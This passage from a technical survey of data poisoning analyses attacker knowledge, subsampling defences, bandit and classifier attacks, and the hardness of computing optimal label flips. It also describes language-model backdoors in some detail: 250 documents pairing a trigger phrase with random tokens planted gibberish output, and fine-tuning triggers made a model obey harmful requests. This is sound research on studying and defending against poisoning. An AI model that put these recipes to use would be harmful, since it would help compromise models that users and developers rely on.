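Setting the first error to ε gives k ≈ n² ln d / ε². Substituting this k into the second error and setting that error to ε gives m ≈ n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴, which is the bound in the theorem.

### How much extra data the learner needs

For a learner that uses n = 100 examples, an attacker who can only delete examples or only flip labels (d = 2), and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constant factors. Doubling n multiplies the bound by 16, and tightening the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000.

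For a defender with a fixed set of a million examples and the same d and ε, the bound covers learners that use about four of those examples.

The bound is even larger when the attacker can replace an example with any other, because d is then the number of possible examples. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, ln d is about 4,350, and the learner with n = 100 would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ images. The equivalence therefore holds only in principle. A polynomial increase counts as modest in complexity theory, but nobody could collect this much data to protect a learner that needs a hundred examples.

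A better proof might lower these numbers, but there is a limit to how far they can fall. Blanc and Valiant show this using the problem of estimating how many different values a distribution can produce. Suppose a lottery has issued either a million tickets, or only 10,000 tickets with numbers scattered among the first million. An observer sees tickets drawn at random with replacement and wants to know how many were issued. The attacker may remove half of the drawn tickets before the observer sees them.

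Against a data-oblivious attacker, the observer only has to look for repeated numbers. A sample of 300 tickets contains 44,850 pairs. If the lottery has issued 10,000 tickets, about 99% of samples this size contain a repeat, and the attacker only makes repeats more likely by removing some numbers in advance. If it has issued a million, the attacker can at most halve the range of numbers, so the chance of a repeat stays below 9%.

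A data-aware attacker sees 600 tickets and chooses which 300 to remove. In the small lottery, about 18 pairs of these tickets match, so the attacker has far more deletions than it needs to remove every repeat. The observer then sees 300 different numbers from either lottery and can't tell the lotteries apart. The attack works until the repeats outnumber the deletions, which requires a number of draws comparable to N, the number of possible values. The observer therefore needs about N draws against the data-aware attacker, compared with about √N against the data-oblivious one.

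This lower bound applies to every method, including those that don't subsample, so a learner designed for n examples may need about n² to withstand a data-aware attacker, compared with the theorem's n⁴. For n = 100, that is at least 10,000 examples. The same comparison for Gaussian mean testing, a more standard statistical problem, also gives a polynomial gap.

The dependence on d is partly unavoidable too, at least for subsampling. Blanc and colleagues showed this for injection, using a test on long strings of +1s and −1s. The test returns "yes" if every string in the subsample closely resembles another. A data-aware attacker can add strings that each resemble many of the clean ones, while a data-oblivious attacker has to add strings without seeing the clean ones, and a random string is unlikely to resemble any of them. For the filter to defeat this attack, m must grow at least in proportion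 to n times the length of the strings, apart from logarithmic factors. Blanc and Valiant extended the argument to other cost functions.

### Where the equivalence fails, and where it costs little

If there are infinitely many possible examples, the bound can become infinite, and the equivalence can then fail completely. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) studied learners that must estimate an unknown distribution from a known class. To estimate it, a learner must bring the error down to a fixed multiple of the attacker's budget share, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. They found a class that a learner can estimate when a data-oblivious attacker injects points, but that no learner can estimate when a data-aware attacker does, however many examples the learner has.

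The attack makes samples from two very different distributions look the same. An attacker who could delete points would do this by removing the points that distinguish a sample of the second distribution from a sample of the first. Lechner and colleagues' attacker instead takes a sample from the first distribution and adds the points that the deleting attacker would have removed from a sample of the second. This attacker sees the sample but does not need to know the distribution it came from.

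The result does not contradict Blanc and Valiant, since their bound depends on the number of possible examples. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived", and a computer stores every example in a finite number of bits, so in practice the domain is finite. But the domain may still be too large for the theorem's guarantee to help, so the infinite case is a warning about problems where the number of possible examples matters.

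At the other extreme, seeing the data gives the attacker very little advantage when the learner only has to decide which of two known distributions produced its examples. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that, up to a constant factor, the learner needs no more examples against a data-aware attacker with budget share η than against a data-oblivious attacker with budget share (1 + δ)η. The margin δ can be arbitrarily small, but the constant grows as δ shrinks. The constant does not depend on the two distributions or, therefore, on the size of their domain.

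The learner in the proof uses all its data. It scores each example by how strongly it favours the first distribution over the second, caps the scores at both ends, and adds them up. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. A data-aware attacker that replaces a share η of N examples can move the total by at most ηNΔ. The most damaging data-oblivious attacker turns examples with the highest score into examples with the lowest, so each change moves the total by the full Δ. With a budget share of 2η, it will almost certainly make at least ηN such changes. A test that withstands this attacker therefore withstands the data-aware one.

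The only extra requirement is a sample large enough to make the number of changes predictable. If η = 0.05 and the data-oblivious attacker has twice the budget of the attacker who sees the data, about 240 examples are enough to keep the chance of a shortfall to at most 5%. If the budget is only 10% larger, the proof requires about 13,200 examples.

This comparison gives one attacker a slightly larger budget, and Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that for some pairs of distributions, a tiny increase in the budget η raises the number of examples needed by a polynomial factor. With exactly equal budgets, the learner could therefore still need many more examples against the data-aware attacker, though at most about the square of the number needed against the other attacker.

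### How the Lasso result fits

The equivalence is compatible with the Lasso separation because Deng and colleagues fix the learner and the number of clean rows, whereas Blanc and Valiant let the learner and the sample size change. Blanc and Valiant show that the data-aware attacker's Succ against the new learner with m examples is close to the data-oblivious attacker's Succ against the old learner with n examples. Blanc and colleagues had already pointed out that Deng and colleagues' Lasso learner would resist the data-aware attacker if the learner used the filter.

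In the earlier illustration with 5,000 irrelevant genes, a gene needed a score (α_j) of 5.29 standard deviations to be selected. The poison could add 2, and the data-aware attacker succeeded 99.3% of the time by finding a gene that had reached 3.29 by chance. Suppose the hospital recruits 100 times as many patients and runs the Lasso on a random hundredth of them, while the attacker still controls the same share of rows. The most promising gene in the full table typically scores about 3.8. Only a tenth of that score (0.38) carries over to the subsample, and the rest of the gene's score there is new random variation, so the attacker's success rate falls to a fraction of 1%.

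So a hundredfold increase is enough in this example. With 300 patients in the subsample, gene activity stored in 16 bits and ε = 0.1, the general bound would require more than 10²³ patients. It is this large because it covers every possible learner, including ones designed to be as fragile as possible.

The hospital could do better still by keeping all its patients and raising the penalty λ in proportion to their number. The relevant genes would still be selected because their scores also grow in proportion to the number of patients, while chance scores grow only with its square root. Measured in standard deviations, the threshold would rise to 52.9 and the effect of the poison to 20, so a gene would have to reach 32.9 by chance for the poison to get it selected. Subsampling requires no analysis of how the learner fails, but someone who understands a particular learner can often use the extra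 data better.

Blanc and Valiant interpret their theorem as showing that keeping data private adds little robustness over making it public. This is true if a polynomial increase in sample size counts as small. But for a hospital with 300 patients and no prospect of more, the advantage of hiding the data is as large as Deng and colleagues found.

### Must the learner hide its random choices?

The subsampling filter still requires that the attacker not know which examples the learner will pick. Suppose m is 100 times n and the attacker may change 10% of the m examples. It can then change ten times as many examples as the learner will use, so if it knew the selection, it could replace the entire subsample.

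The selection is much easier to keep secret than a training set. The owner can make it after the data are final, when the attacker can no longer use it. The random seed behind the selection is also short and easy to replace.

For targeted attacks, some learners can reveal their random choices without any loss. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the whole training set and the test point, and may replace a share η of the training examples. The learner's error rate is compared with that of the best rule in some class, such as all straight-line classifiers. The VC dimension of the class, v, measures how rich the class is. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way.

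If some rule in the class makes no errors, hiding the learner's random choices from the attacker reduces the error by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and colleagues found that the best achievable error in this case is of order vη, and that a learner that makes no random choices can reach it.

A learner needs randomness when even the best rule makes errors, which is called the agnostic case. Suppose a deterministic learner sees 10,000 tosses of a coin and predicts that the next toss will be whichever side came up more often. If the coin is fair, the number of heads is almost always within 200 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the next toss and can change 2% of the data can almost always make the opposite side the majority. The learner is then wrong nearly every time, compared with half the time without the attack.

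Other deterministic learners have the same weakness. Any sensible learner predicts tails when the coin nearly always lands tails and heads when it nearly always lands heads, so its prediction must switch at some bias in between. The attacker can exploit the learner when the coin's bias is at that switching point. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to make at least twice as many errors as the best rule.

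A randomised learner can switch gradually between predicting tails and predicting heads. If its probability of predicting heads rises smoothly with the share of heads in the data, changing 2% of the tosses changes that probability only a little. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues built such a learner for general classes. It picks a rule at random, favouring those with fewer training errors. Its error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(vη), apart from logarithmic factors, and they show that no learner can do better.

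The coin also shows why √η is the limit when v = 1. To do well without an attack, the learner must switch from nearly always predicting tails to nearly always predicting heads as the coin's bias rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η, or from 0.4 to 0.6 if η is 0.01. Somewhere in this range, a shift of 0.02 in the bias must change the probability of predicting heads by about 0.1, and the attacker can exploit a coin with that bias. This attacker knows the coin's bias and the toss it wants the learner to get wrong, but it shifts the bias without seeing the training tosses. Since the upper limit holds even for an attacker who sees them, seeing the sample helps by at most a logarithmic factor here.

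Chornomaz and colleagues show that for any learner with hidden random bits, there is another whose guarantee is at least as good even when the attacker sees its random bits, which makes it effectively deterministic. For the coin, the new learner draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if the old learner's probability of heads is above u. Suppose the next toss is heads, the old learner would predict heads with probability 0.6 on the clean data, and the attacker can lower this to 0.5 but no further. Whatever u is, the attacker does best by lowering the probability to 0.5. The new learner then wrongly predicts tails if u is at least 0.5, which happens half the time whether or not the attacker sees u.

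The learner uses a single random threshold u for every training set. If it instead made a separate random draw for each possible training set, an attacker who saw all the draws could search the training sets within its budget for one whose draw gave the wrong answer, and there are so many that it would almost certainly find one. With a single threshold this search is useless, because a training set that is worse for the learner than another at one value of u is never better at a different value.

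The learner must also draw u after the data distribution is fixed. Someone who knew u beforehand and could choose the distribution would pick a coin right at the switching point, and the learner would be as vulnerable as a deterministic one.

With the same construction, a subsampling learner could in principle publish its random bits. It would compute the share of all possible subsamples that lead to a particular prediction and compare that share with u. But computing the share exactly would require training on every possible subsample, and estimating it from a few public subsamples would again reveal to the attacker which examples to change.

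## How far can an attacker get without knowing the distribution or the model?

A blind attacker, who knows neither the training data nor their distribution, can still slow a learner down, and with enough poison can stop it from learning at all. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) proves this for an attacker who injects data without knowing the learner's algorithm and knows only a family of distributions that contains the true one. In one of the paper's examples, a web user sends an online service false data along with the real data to keep the service from working out their income.

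### Poison that works for every candidate

Each candidate distribution has a parameter θ, such as its mean, and the learner estimates θ from n examples. Each example is genuine with probability α and otherwise comes from a malicious distribution G that the attacker fixes in advance. Beatson and colleagues measure the damage by the minimax risk M, the expected squared error of the best possible estimator at the value of θ where its error is largest. An attack that raises M harms every learner, no matter how much computation the learner uses.

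To raise M, the attacker makes different values of θ produce similar data. If θ₁ and θ₂ lead to almost the same poisoned data, no learner can tell them apart, so it must do badly on at least one of them. Beatson and colleagues use a standard bound of this kind, Le Cam's:

M ≥ L · (½ − √(nD) / (2√2)).

Here L is the squared distance between θ₁ and θ₂, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two poisoned distributions, which is small when they are hard to tell apart from samples. The bound is positive when nD is below 2, so an attack that halves D doubles the number of examples up to which the bound stays positive.

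The simplest attack spreads the poison evenly over all possible values. For example, suppose the learner must tell whether a coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, and the attacker replaces half the tosses with those of a fair coin. The learner now sees 55% or 45% heads. The gap has halved, so the learner needs about four times as many tosses, whereas deleting half the tosses would only have doubled the number. But a learner that knows G and α can allow for the poison and will eventually get the right answer.

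The general theorem for this attack limits the effective sample size to at most nα²/(1 − α) times the volume of the range of possible data. With a volume of 1, this limit is lower than the number of honest examples, αn, only when more than half the data are malicious.

A learner that does not know G is more vulnerable. In the "mimic" attack, the poison comes from the same family as the honest data. If 40% of the tosses come from the opposite coin, the learner sees 52% heads instead of 60%, or 48% instead of 40%. The gap is a fifth of what it was, so the learner needs about 25 times as many tosses to tell the coins apart. Beatson and colleagues prove a weaker limit, an effective sample size of n(2α − 1)²/(1 − α). This is a tenfold reduction here, and there is no reduction unless more than a quarter of the data are malicious. They acknowledge that their bounds may not be tight. When half the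 tosses come from the opposite coin, the learner sees 50% heads whichever coin is the honest one, so more data cannot help.

However, a blind attacker does not know which coin is the opposite one. Beatson and colleagues take the worst case over the true distribution and the poison together, so their bound shows that no learner can guarantee a good answer for every combination. This is weaker than showing that a blind attacker can always cause a bad answer. An attacker who controls half the tosses and picks one of the two coins at random will pick the opposite coin half the time. When that happens, the learner has to guess, so it is wrong a quarter of the time overall.

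The attacker can do better by choosing from more coins. For example, it can pick one at random from six that land heads 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. If the true coin lands heads 60% of the time, the learner sees a heads rate of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely. If the true coin lands heads 40% of the time, the learner sees 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, again equally likely. Five of the six values are the same in both cases, so even a learner who has unlimited data and knows the attacker's method is wrong about 42% of the time.

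Beatson and colleagues left for later work an "informed" attacker, who knows the true distribution but not the sample. Deng and colleagues went on to study this data-oblivious attacker. In the coin example, the informed attacker always picks the opposite coin and the learner is wrong 50% of the time, only eight percentage points more than with a blind attacker. Smaller budgets give the same error rates when the candidate coins are closer together. With 10% poison, for example, a blind attacker can make the learner confuse a 51% coin with a 49% coin 42% of the time.

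### Attacking a learner without watching it

Some learners choose their own data. In a bandit problem, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. For example, a news site chooses which article to show each visitor and sees whether the visitor clicks. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) gives a three-phase attack that makes such a learner settle on an arm of the attacker's choice, even though the attacker never sees which arms it picks.

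1. The attacker sets the reward of every arm to 0, so that all arms look equally bad and the learner tries each of them many times.
2. The attacker sets the reward of the target arm to 1 and leaves the others at 0.
3. The attacker stops, and the learner receives honest rewards for the rest of the T rounds.

One of their simulations shows why the effect lasts. The learner is UCB, which scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(log T / number of picks), and picks the arm with the highest score. The simulation runs for 50,000 rounds with two arms, whose mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and the attacker wants the learner to pick the second. The first phase lasts 34 rounds, or about 17 picks of each arm, and leaves the better arm with an average of 0 and a bonus just under 0.8. In the second phase, 66 rewards of 1 raise the target arm's average to about 0.8. Unaltered rewards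 then keep it there, so the target's score stays above the better arm's. The learner hardly ever picks the better arm again, so it gets too few new rewards from that arm to correct its average.

By the same reasoning, if the target arm has mean reward μ, every other arm needs about (log T)/μ² zeros before its score falls below μ. Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy analysed three learners, which require the following amounts of poisoning.

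| Learner | How it picks an arm | Rounds the attacker must corrupt (order of magnitude) | Rounds corrupted in the simulation, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | highest average plus bonus | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| Thompson sampling | random draw from its beliefs about each arm | K log T / μ² | 100 |
| ε-greedy | best average so far, or a random arm with probability ε | Tε/μ + K, ignoring logarithms | 300 |

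In each case, with probability close to 1, the learner picks the target arm in all but a similar number of rounds. A more general theorem covers every learner that chooses arms using only each arm's average reward and number of picks. If such a learner does well without an attack, there is some problem on which an attacker can make it lose a constant amount per round by corrupting a share of the rounds that shrinks toward zero. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2025) extends the approach to two algorithms that learn to order a list of results.

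This data-oblivious attacker must still know the mean rewards, the number of rounds and the learner's algorithm to set the length of the first two phases. A variant doesn't need to know the mean rewards in advance, but it must see the honest rewards, because it continues the first phase until it has estimated the target arm's mean. Its attack cost is of the same order. As written, its stopping rule also uses the number of times the learner has picked the target arm, which an observation-free attacker cannot see. Counting rounds instead would probably fix this, since the attacker in this model can see every arm's reward in every round.

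*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who watches the learner but doesn't know the mean rewards. An attacker who knew them could lower the reward each time the learner picked a non-target arm, by just enough to make that arm look worse than the target. Lowering every such reward by a fixed amount works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm, which the attacker doesn't know. The paper's attacker estimates the gaps from the rewards it sees. Against ε-greedy and UCB, the total amount by which it changes rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, and is close to the total for an attacker who knows the means.

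Jun and colleagues add up the changes to the rewards that the learner receives, while Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy count every round in which the attacker alters any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm. By the second measure, an attacker who wanted to copy Jun and colleagues' strategy but could not see a randomised learner's choices would have to corrupt every round.

An attacker sometimes has to watch the learner's choices to succeed, as the bandit algorithm EXP3 shows. EXP3 does nearly as well as the best single arm even if an adversary sets every reward, provided the adversary does so before seeing EXP3's choice for that round. EXP3 therefore still does well against an attacker who observes nothing and corrupts only a small share of the rounds, because the arm that looks best is also nearly the best in truth. But *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and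 Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that can take over any bandit algorithm, without knowing which one it is, by watching its choices and adapting. This attacker can lower the reward exactly when the learner picks an arm the attacker doesn't want, and EXP3's guarantee does not cover rewards that depend on its current choice. Watching makes no such difference against a non-random learner like UCB, because its past observations determine its picks.

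### Practising on a substitute

Attackers who do not know the data or the model usually prepare their poison with surrogate data, a surrogate learner, or both. The attack transfers if the same poison works on the real target. If an attack that relies on both surrogates fails, either one could be the cause.

Two studies from 2018 tested transfer for several kinds of classifier. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* introduced FAIL, a framework for evaluating realistic attackers along several dimensions, and StingRay, a targeted attack designed to get past existing defences. StingRay proved practical on four classification tasks with three classifiers. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues) combined theory with experiments on linear and non-linear classifiers. Transfer depended mainly on how vulnerable the target model was to begin with and how complex the surrogate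 was.

The surrogate's complexity probably matters for much the same reason that a fifth of the data helped so little in the Lasso experiments. A very flexible surrogate fits accidental patterns in the attacker's own data. The victim's data lacks those patterns, so the poison can't exploit them there. The attacker also can't control how vulnerable the target is, so the same surrogate attack could look strong or weak depending on which victim model the researchers chose.

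Later results for neural networks have been less encouraging for attackers. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues as showing that targeted attacks on image classifiers do much worse when the attacker has to use a surrogate model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the clean training set, the model's architecture and the training method in their own tests.

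### Some test points are much harder to attack

Even with all this knowledge, success depended heavily on the test point. In a paper first circulated in September 2025, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could make invisible changes to 1% of the training images, and wanted the model to assign a chosen test image to a chosen wrong class. The researchers took 100 test images of planes and tried to move each into all nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but 58.67% of the 900 attempts worked in all eight runs and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of runs.

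Images that a model classifies easily tend to be harder to attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained clean models from many random starting points and recorded how often each test image was labelled correctly throughout training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images labelled correctly most often, compared with 93.83% on the 50 labelled correctly least often. Part of this gap arises because clean models often misclassify images in the second group anyway, so some of them need little or no poison. Across all ten classes, the clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 image–label pairs, and the researchers excluded those 1,135 from a later comparison.

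The score is better at picking out extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the main attack's success was −0.144, although it was −0.511 for a second attack. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where some attacks did worst on the images it rated easiest. The researchers suggest that the model had too few training images per class. On CIFAR-10, the score predicted success better when the poisoning budget was small. With a 1% budget, attacks on dog images succeeded 96.3% of the time for high-scoring images and 98.8% for low-scoring ones. With a 0.1% budget, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

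The attacker's knowledge was the same throughout these tests, but for planes the choice of target alone changed the success rate by about 47 percentage points. Experiments comparing informed and uninformed attackers therefore have to give both the same test points as targets. Otherwise, a few easy targets could make knowledge look more or less useful than it is.

### The same 250 documents for small and large language models

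An attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model may need almost no knowledge. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues published the largest experiments yet on poisoning during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the behaviour at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

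Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, a public collection, followed by a short trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from a public vocabulary list. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input. The attacker does not need the rest of the training text, a copy of the model or a surrogate, and a laptop could produce all 250 documents in moments. By contrast, some of the attacks on image classifiers take between 40 seconds and more than an hour on a graphics card for a single target.

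Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. According to Anthropic's account, its perplexity rose by about 240 with 250 documents, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

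A likely reason clean text doesn't dilute the poison is that almost none of it contains the trigger. Poison meant to shift an average has to outweigh the honest data, so its effect depends on its share of the total. Here, though, the poisoned documents supply nearly all the evidence about what follows the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution that does occur.

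The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share for other hidden behaviours. In one experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model, Pythia, with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. They did this during fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, without seeing the model itself.

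The behaviours in these experiments are narrow, and the models work normally without the trigger, as a backdoor attacker would want. The experiments therefore don't measure how many documents it would take to make a model worse in general. The number could also be higher for more complicated behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that makes a model safe to release, but when they continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not continue beyond 13 billion parameters.

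The study also assumed that all the poison reaches the training set. Anthropic argues that getting it there is the attacker's main difficulty, and that the exact number of documents matters less, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. To get a page included, the attacker may also need to know how the developer collects and filters its text.

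### Upper limits on the knowledge an attacker needs

The transfer and pretraining experiments measure how often particular attacks succeed. The success rate of an attack that uses only view V is a lower bound on Succ(V, T, k), so an attacker needs no more knowledge than V contains to reach that rate. The 250-document result sets a very low upper limit on what an attacker needs for simple backdoors.

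Succ depends on the best attack, which the researchers may not have tried, so a failed attack does not set a lower limit. One recipe failed with 100 documents, but a better one might succeed with 100 or fewer. The drop in success with surrogates may be due as much to how they were built as to the missing knowledge. To show that an attacker needs to know something, one has to rule out every attack that works without it. Deng and colleagues did this for the Lasso, and EXP3's guarantee does it for attackers who cannot see the learner's choices.

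## How hard is it to compute the best attack when the training data are known?

An attacker who has the whole training set and knows the learner must still work out which changes to make. For some common learners, finding the smallest set of changes that succeeds is NP-hard, while for others it is quick. An attacker can do a lot of damage without finding the best attack, so a proof that the best attack is hard to find is not enough to show that the learner is safe.

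### A problem inside a problem

To compute an attack, the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another, which mathematicians call bilevel optimisation. The attacker looks for the training set D′ that solves

maximise J(θ′) over all D′ in T(D), where θ′ is the θ that minimises L(θ, D′).

D is the clean training set, and T(D) is the collection of training sets the attacker can produce within its budget. The learner solves the inner problem by finding the parameters θ′ with the lowest training loss L on the poisoned data. The attacker solves the outer problem, in which J scores the resulting model, for example by counting the test emails it gets wrong. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues replace the inner minimisation with the victim's actual training procedure, which may stop before the loss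 reaches its minimum.

Changes to the training data interact through training, so the attacker can't find the best attack by measuring the harm each change does alone and picking the most harmful ones. For example, if the training set contains two copies of the same email, flipping both labels may change the prediction even though flipping only one does not.

Brute force always finds the best attack, but it soon becomes too slow. If the attacker can flip ten labels, doubling the size of the training set multiplies the number of sets of flips to try by about 1,000. If the attacker can flip 1% of the labels in a training set of m examples, there are roughly 2^(0.08m) sets to try, and that number doubles with every 12 or 13 examples added.

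### Label flips and vertex cover

When the attacker flips labels to fool a linear classifier, there is probably no way to compute the best attack that is much faster than brute force on every training set. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the example positive if the total is zero or more. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta and colleagues define a training set's robustness, for a given target, as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the label the attacker wants. Their Theorem 1 states that deciding whether this number is below a threshold κ is NP-complete.

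The proof translates vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, into label flipping. A vertex cover of a network is a set of its points (vertices) that includes at least one end of every link (edge). Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a network has a vertex cover below a given size is NP-complete.

The translation turns each vertex and each edge into a training example. For a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, the examples have four features.

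| Example | Features | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | negative |
| Corner 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | negative |
| Corner 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | negative |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | positive |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | positive |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | positive |
| Target | (0, 0, 0, 1) | negative (wanted by the attacker) |

Suppose for now that the score is only the weighted sum of the features. A negative label on a corner then forces that corner's weight below zero, and the label the attacker wants for the target forces the fourth weight below zero. The score of edge 1–2 is the sum of weights 1, 2 and 4. Its label requires a positive score, which is impossible if all three weights are negative. The attacker must therefore flip the label of corner 1, corner 2 or the edge itself. The same is true of every other edge and its two corners.

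The attacker loses nothing by flipping only corner labels, because flipping a corner's label deals with every edge that meets there, while flipping an edge's label deals only with that edge. The flipped corners must then form a vertex cover. In a triangle, one corner leaves the opposite edge uncovered, so the attacker needs two flips. Flipping corners 1 and 2 is enough, because the weights (3, 3, −1, −1) then fit all six training labels and make the target negative.

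The same construction works for any network, so a fast method for finding the smallest number of flips would also find the smallest vertex cover. The problem is in NP as well, because anyone can quickly check a proposed set of flips. (The paper's proof uses Gaussian elimination for this check. That method solves equations, whereas fitting a classifier means solving inequalities, but linear programming does this in polynomial time.)

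### The missing bias term

Gupta and colleagues define their classifiers with a bias b, a constant added to the score, but their proof works only if b is zero or positive. If b can be negative, the attacker in the triangle example needs no flips. Suppose the classifier's score is five times the sum of the features, minus 10. Every corner and the target have one non-zero feature, so they score −5. Every edge has three, so it scores 5. This classifier fits all the clean labels and already gives the target the label the attacker wants. This works for every network, so the number of flips needed no longer depends on the size of the smallest vertex cover.

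The mistake is in the step from a corner's negative label to a negative weight. With a bias, the label shows only that the weight plus b is negative. Adding up this condition for two corners and the target gives

w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + 3b < 0.

The edge's score is w₁ + w₂ + w₄ + b, which is the same sum minus 2b. If b is zero or positive, the score is still negative and the argument works. If b is negative, the score is higher than the sum and can be positive. In the example, b is −10 and the sum is −15, so the edge's score is 5.

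The theorem is therefore correct as it stands for classifiers through the origin, which have no bias. It extends to classifiers with a bias b if we add κ positively labeled copies of the origin, the example whose features are all zero, to the training set. The origin's score is b, so a classifier with a negative bias gets all κ copies wrong, and the attacker would have to flip all κ labels to use it. The problem is to decide whether fewer than κ flips are enough, so any attack that qualifies has a bias of zero or more, and the argument about edges applies again.

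The other direction also holds. Given a vertex cover with fewer than κ vertices, the attacker can flip the labels of those vertices. A classifier with weight 3 on their features, weight −1 on every other feature and a bias of ½ then scores the origin at ½, each edge at 1½ or more, and the target at −½, so everything fits. The added examples are few enough because κ never has to exceed the number of vertices. If duplicates are not allowed, the attacker can instead add pairs of positive examples at 1 and −1, 2 and −2, and so on along a new axis. The two scores in each pair add up to twice the bias, so a negative bias requires at least one flip per pair.

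In both versions, some linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly, and the learner can find one in polynomial time, so only the attacker's problem is hard.

### Bounds on fifteen datasets

Because the exact number of labels an attacker must flip is hard to compute, Gupta and colleagues built a tool, RobustRange, that finds a lower and an upper bound. For the upper bound, it adds copies of the target with the wanted label, one more than there are training examples, and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the target the wanted label, the attacker can flip every training label the classifier gets wrong, and the number of these labels is the upper bound.

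For the lower bound, RobustRange splits the training set into parts, finds the exact minimum number of errors for each part, and adds these minimums together. The total can't exceed the true minimum for the whole set, because any classifier for the whole set makes at least the minimum number of errors on each part. But the total can be far below the true minimum, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part with fewer examples than features, and such a part then adds zero to the total.

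The researchers ran the tool on 15 datasets with an 8-core computer. Computing the upper bound took less than two minutes per test point on average, and computing the lower bound took less than four. The table gives averages for four of the datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the poisoned data gave the target the label the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Lower bound (flips) | Upper bound (flips) | Success after flipping |
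|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (4 or 0) | 1,404 | 16 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| SST, word counts | 6,920 | 300 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan decisions | 11,200 | 18 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 41 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are far apart. The average lower bound is above zero on eleven datasets (ten, according to the paper's text) but above one flip on only four. The lower bound can still be informative for individual test points. On the census data, its median is zero, but it is above 500 flips for 5% of test points.

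The number that the tool bounds from above and below can also be lower than the budget a real attacker needs, because several classifiers may fit the poisoned labels and the learner may choose one that still labels the target correctly. This probably explains why about 11 flips succeeded only 17% of the time on the digits.

On noisy data, the definition can overstate the number of flips needed, because it requires a classifier that fits every poisoned label, while ordinary learners accept some training errors. Suppose the best linear classifier makes 1,000 errors on the clean data, and the best one that gives the target the label the attacker wants makes 1,001. By the definition, the attacker needs 1,001 flips. But if the learner picks the classifier with the fewest errors, a single flip can make it pick the second one.

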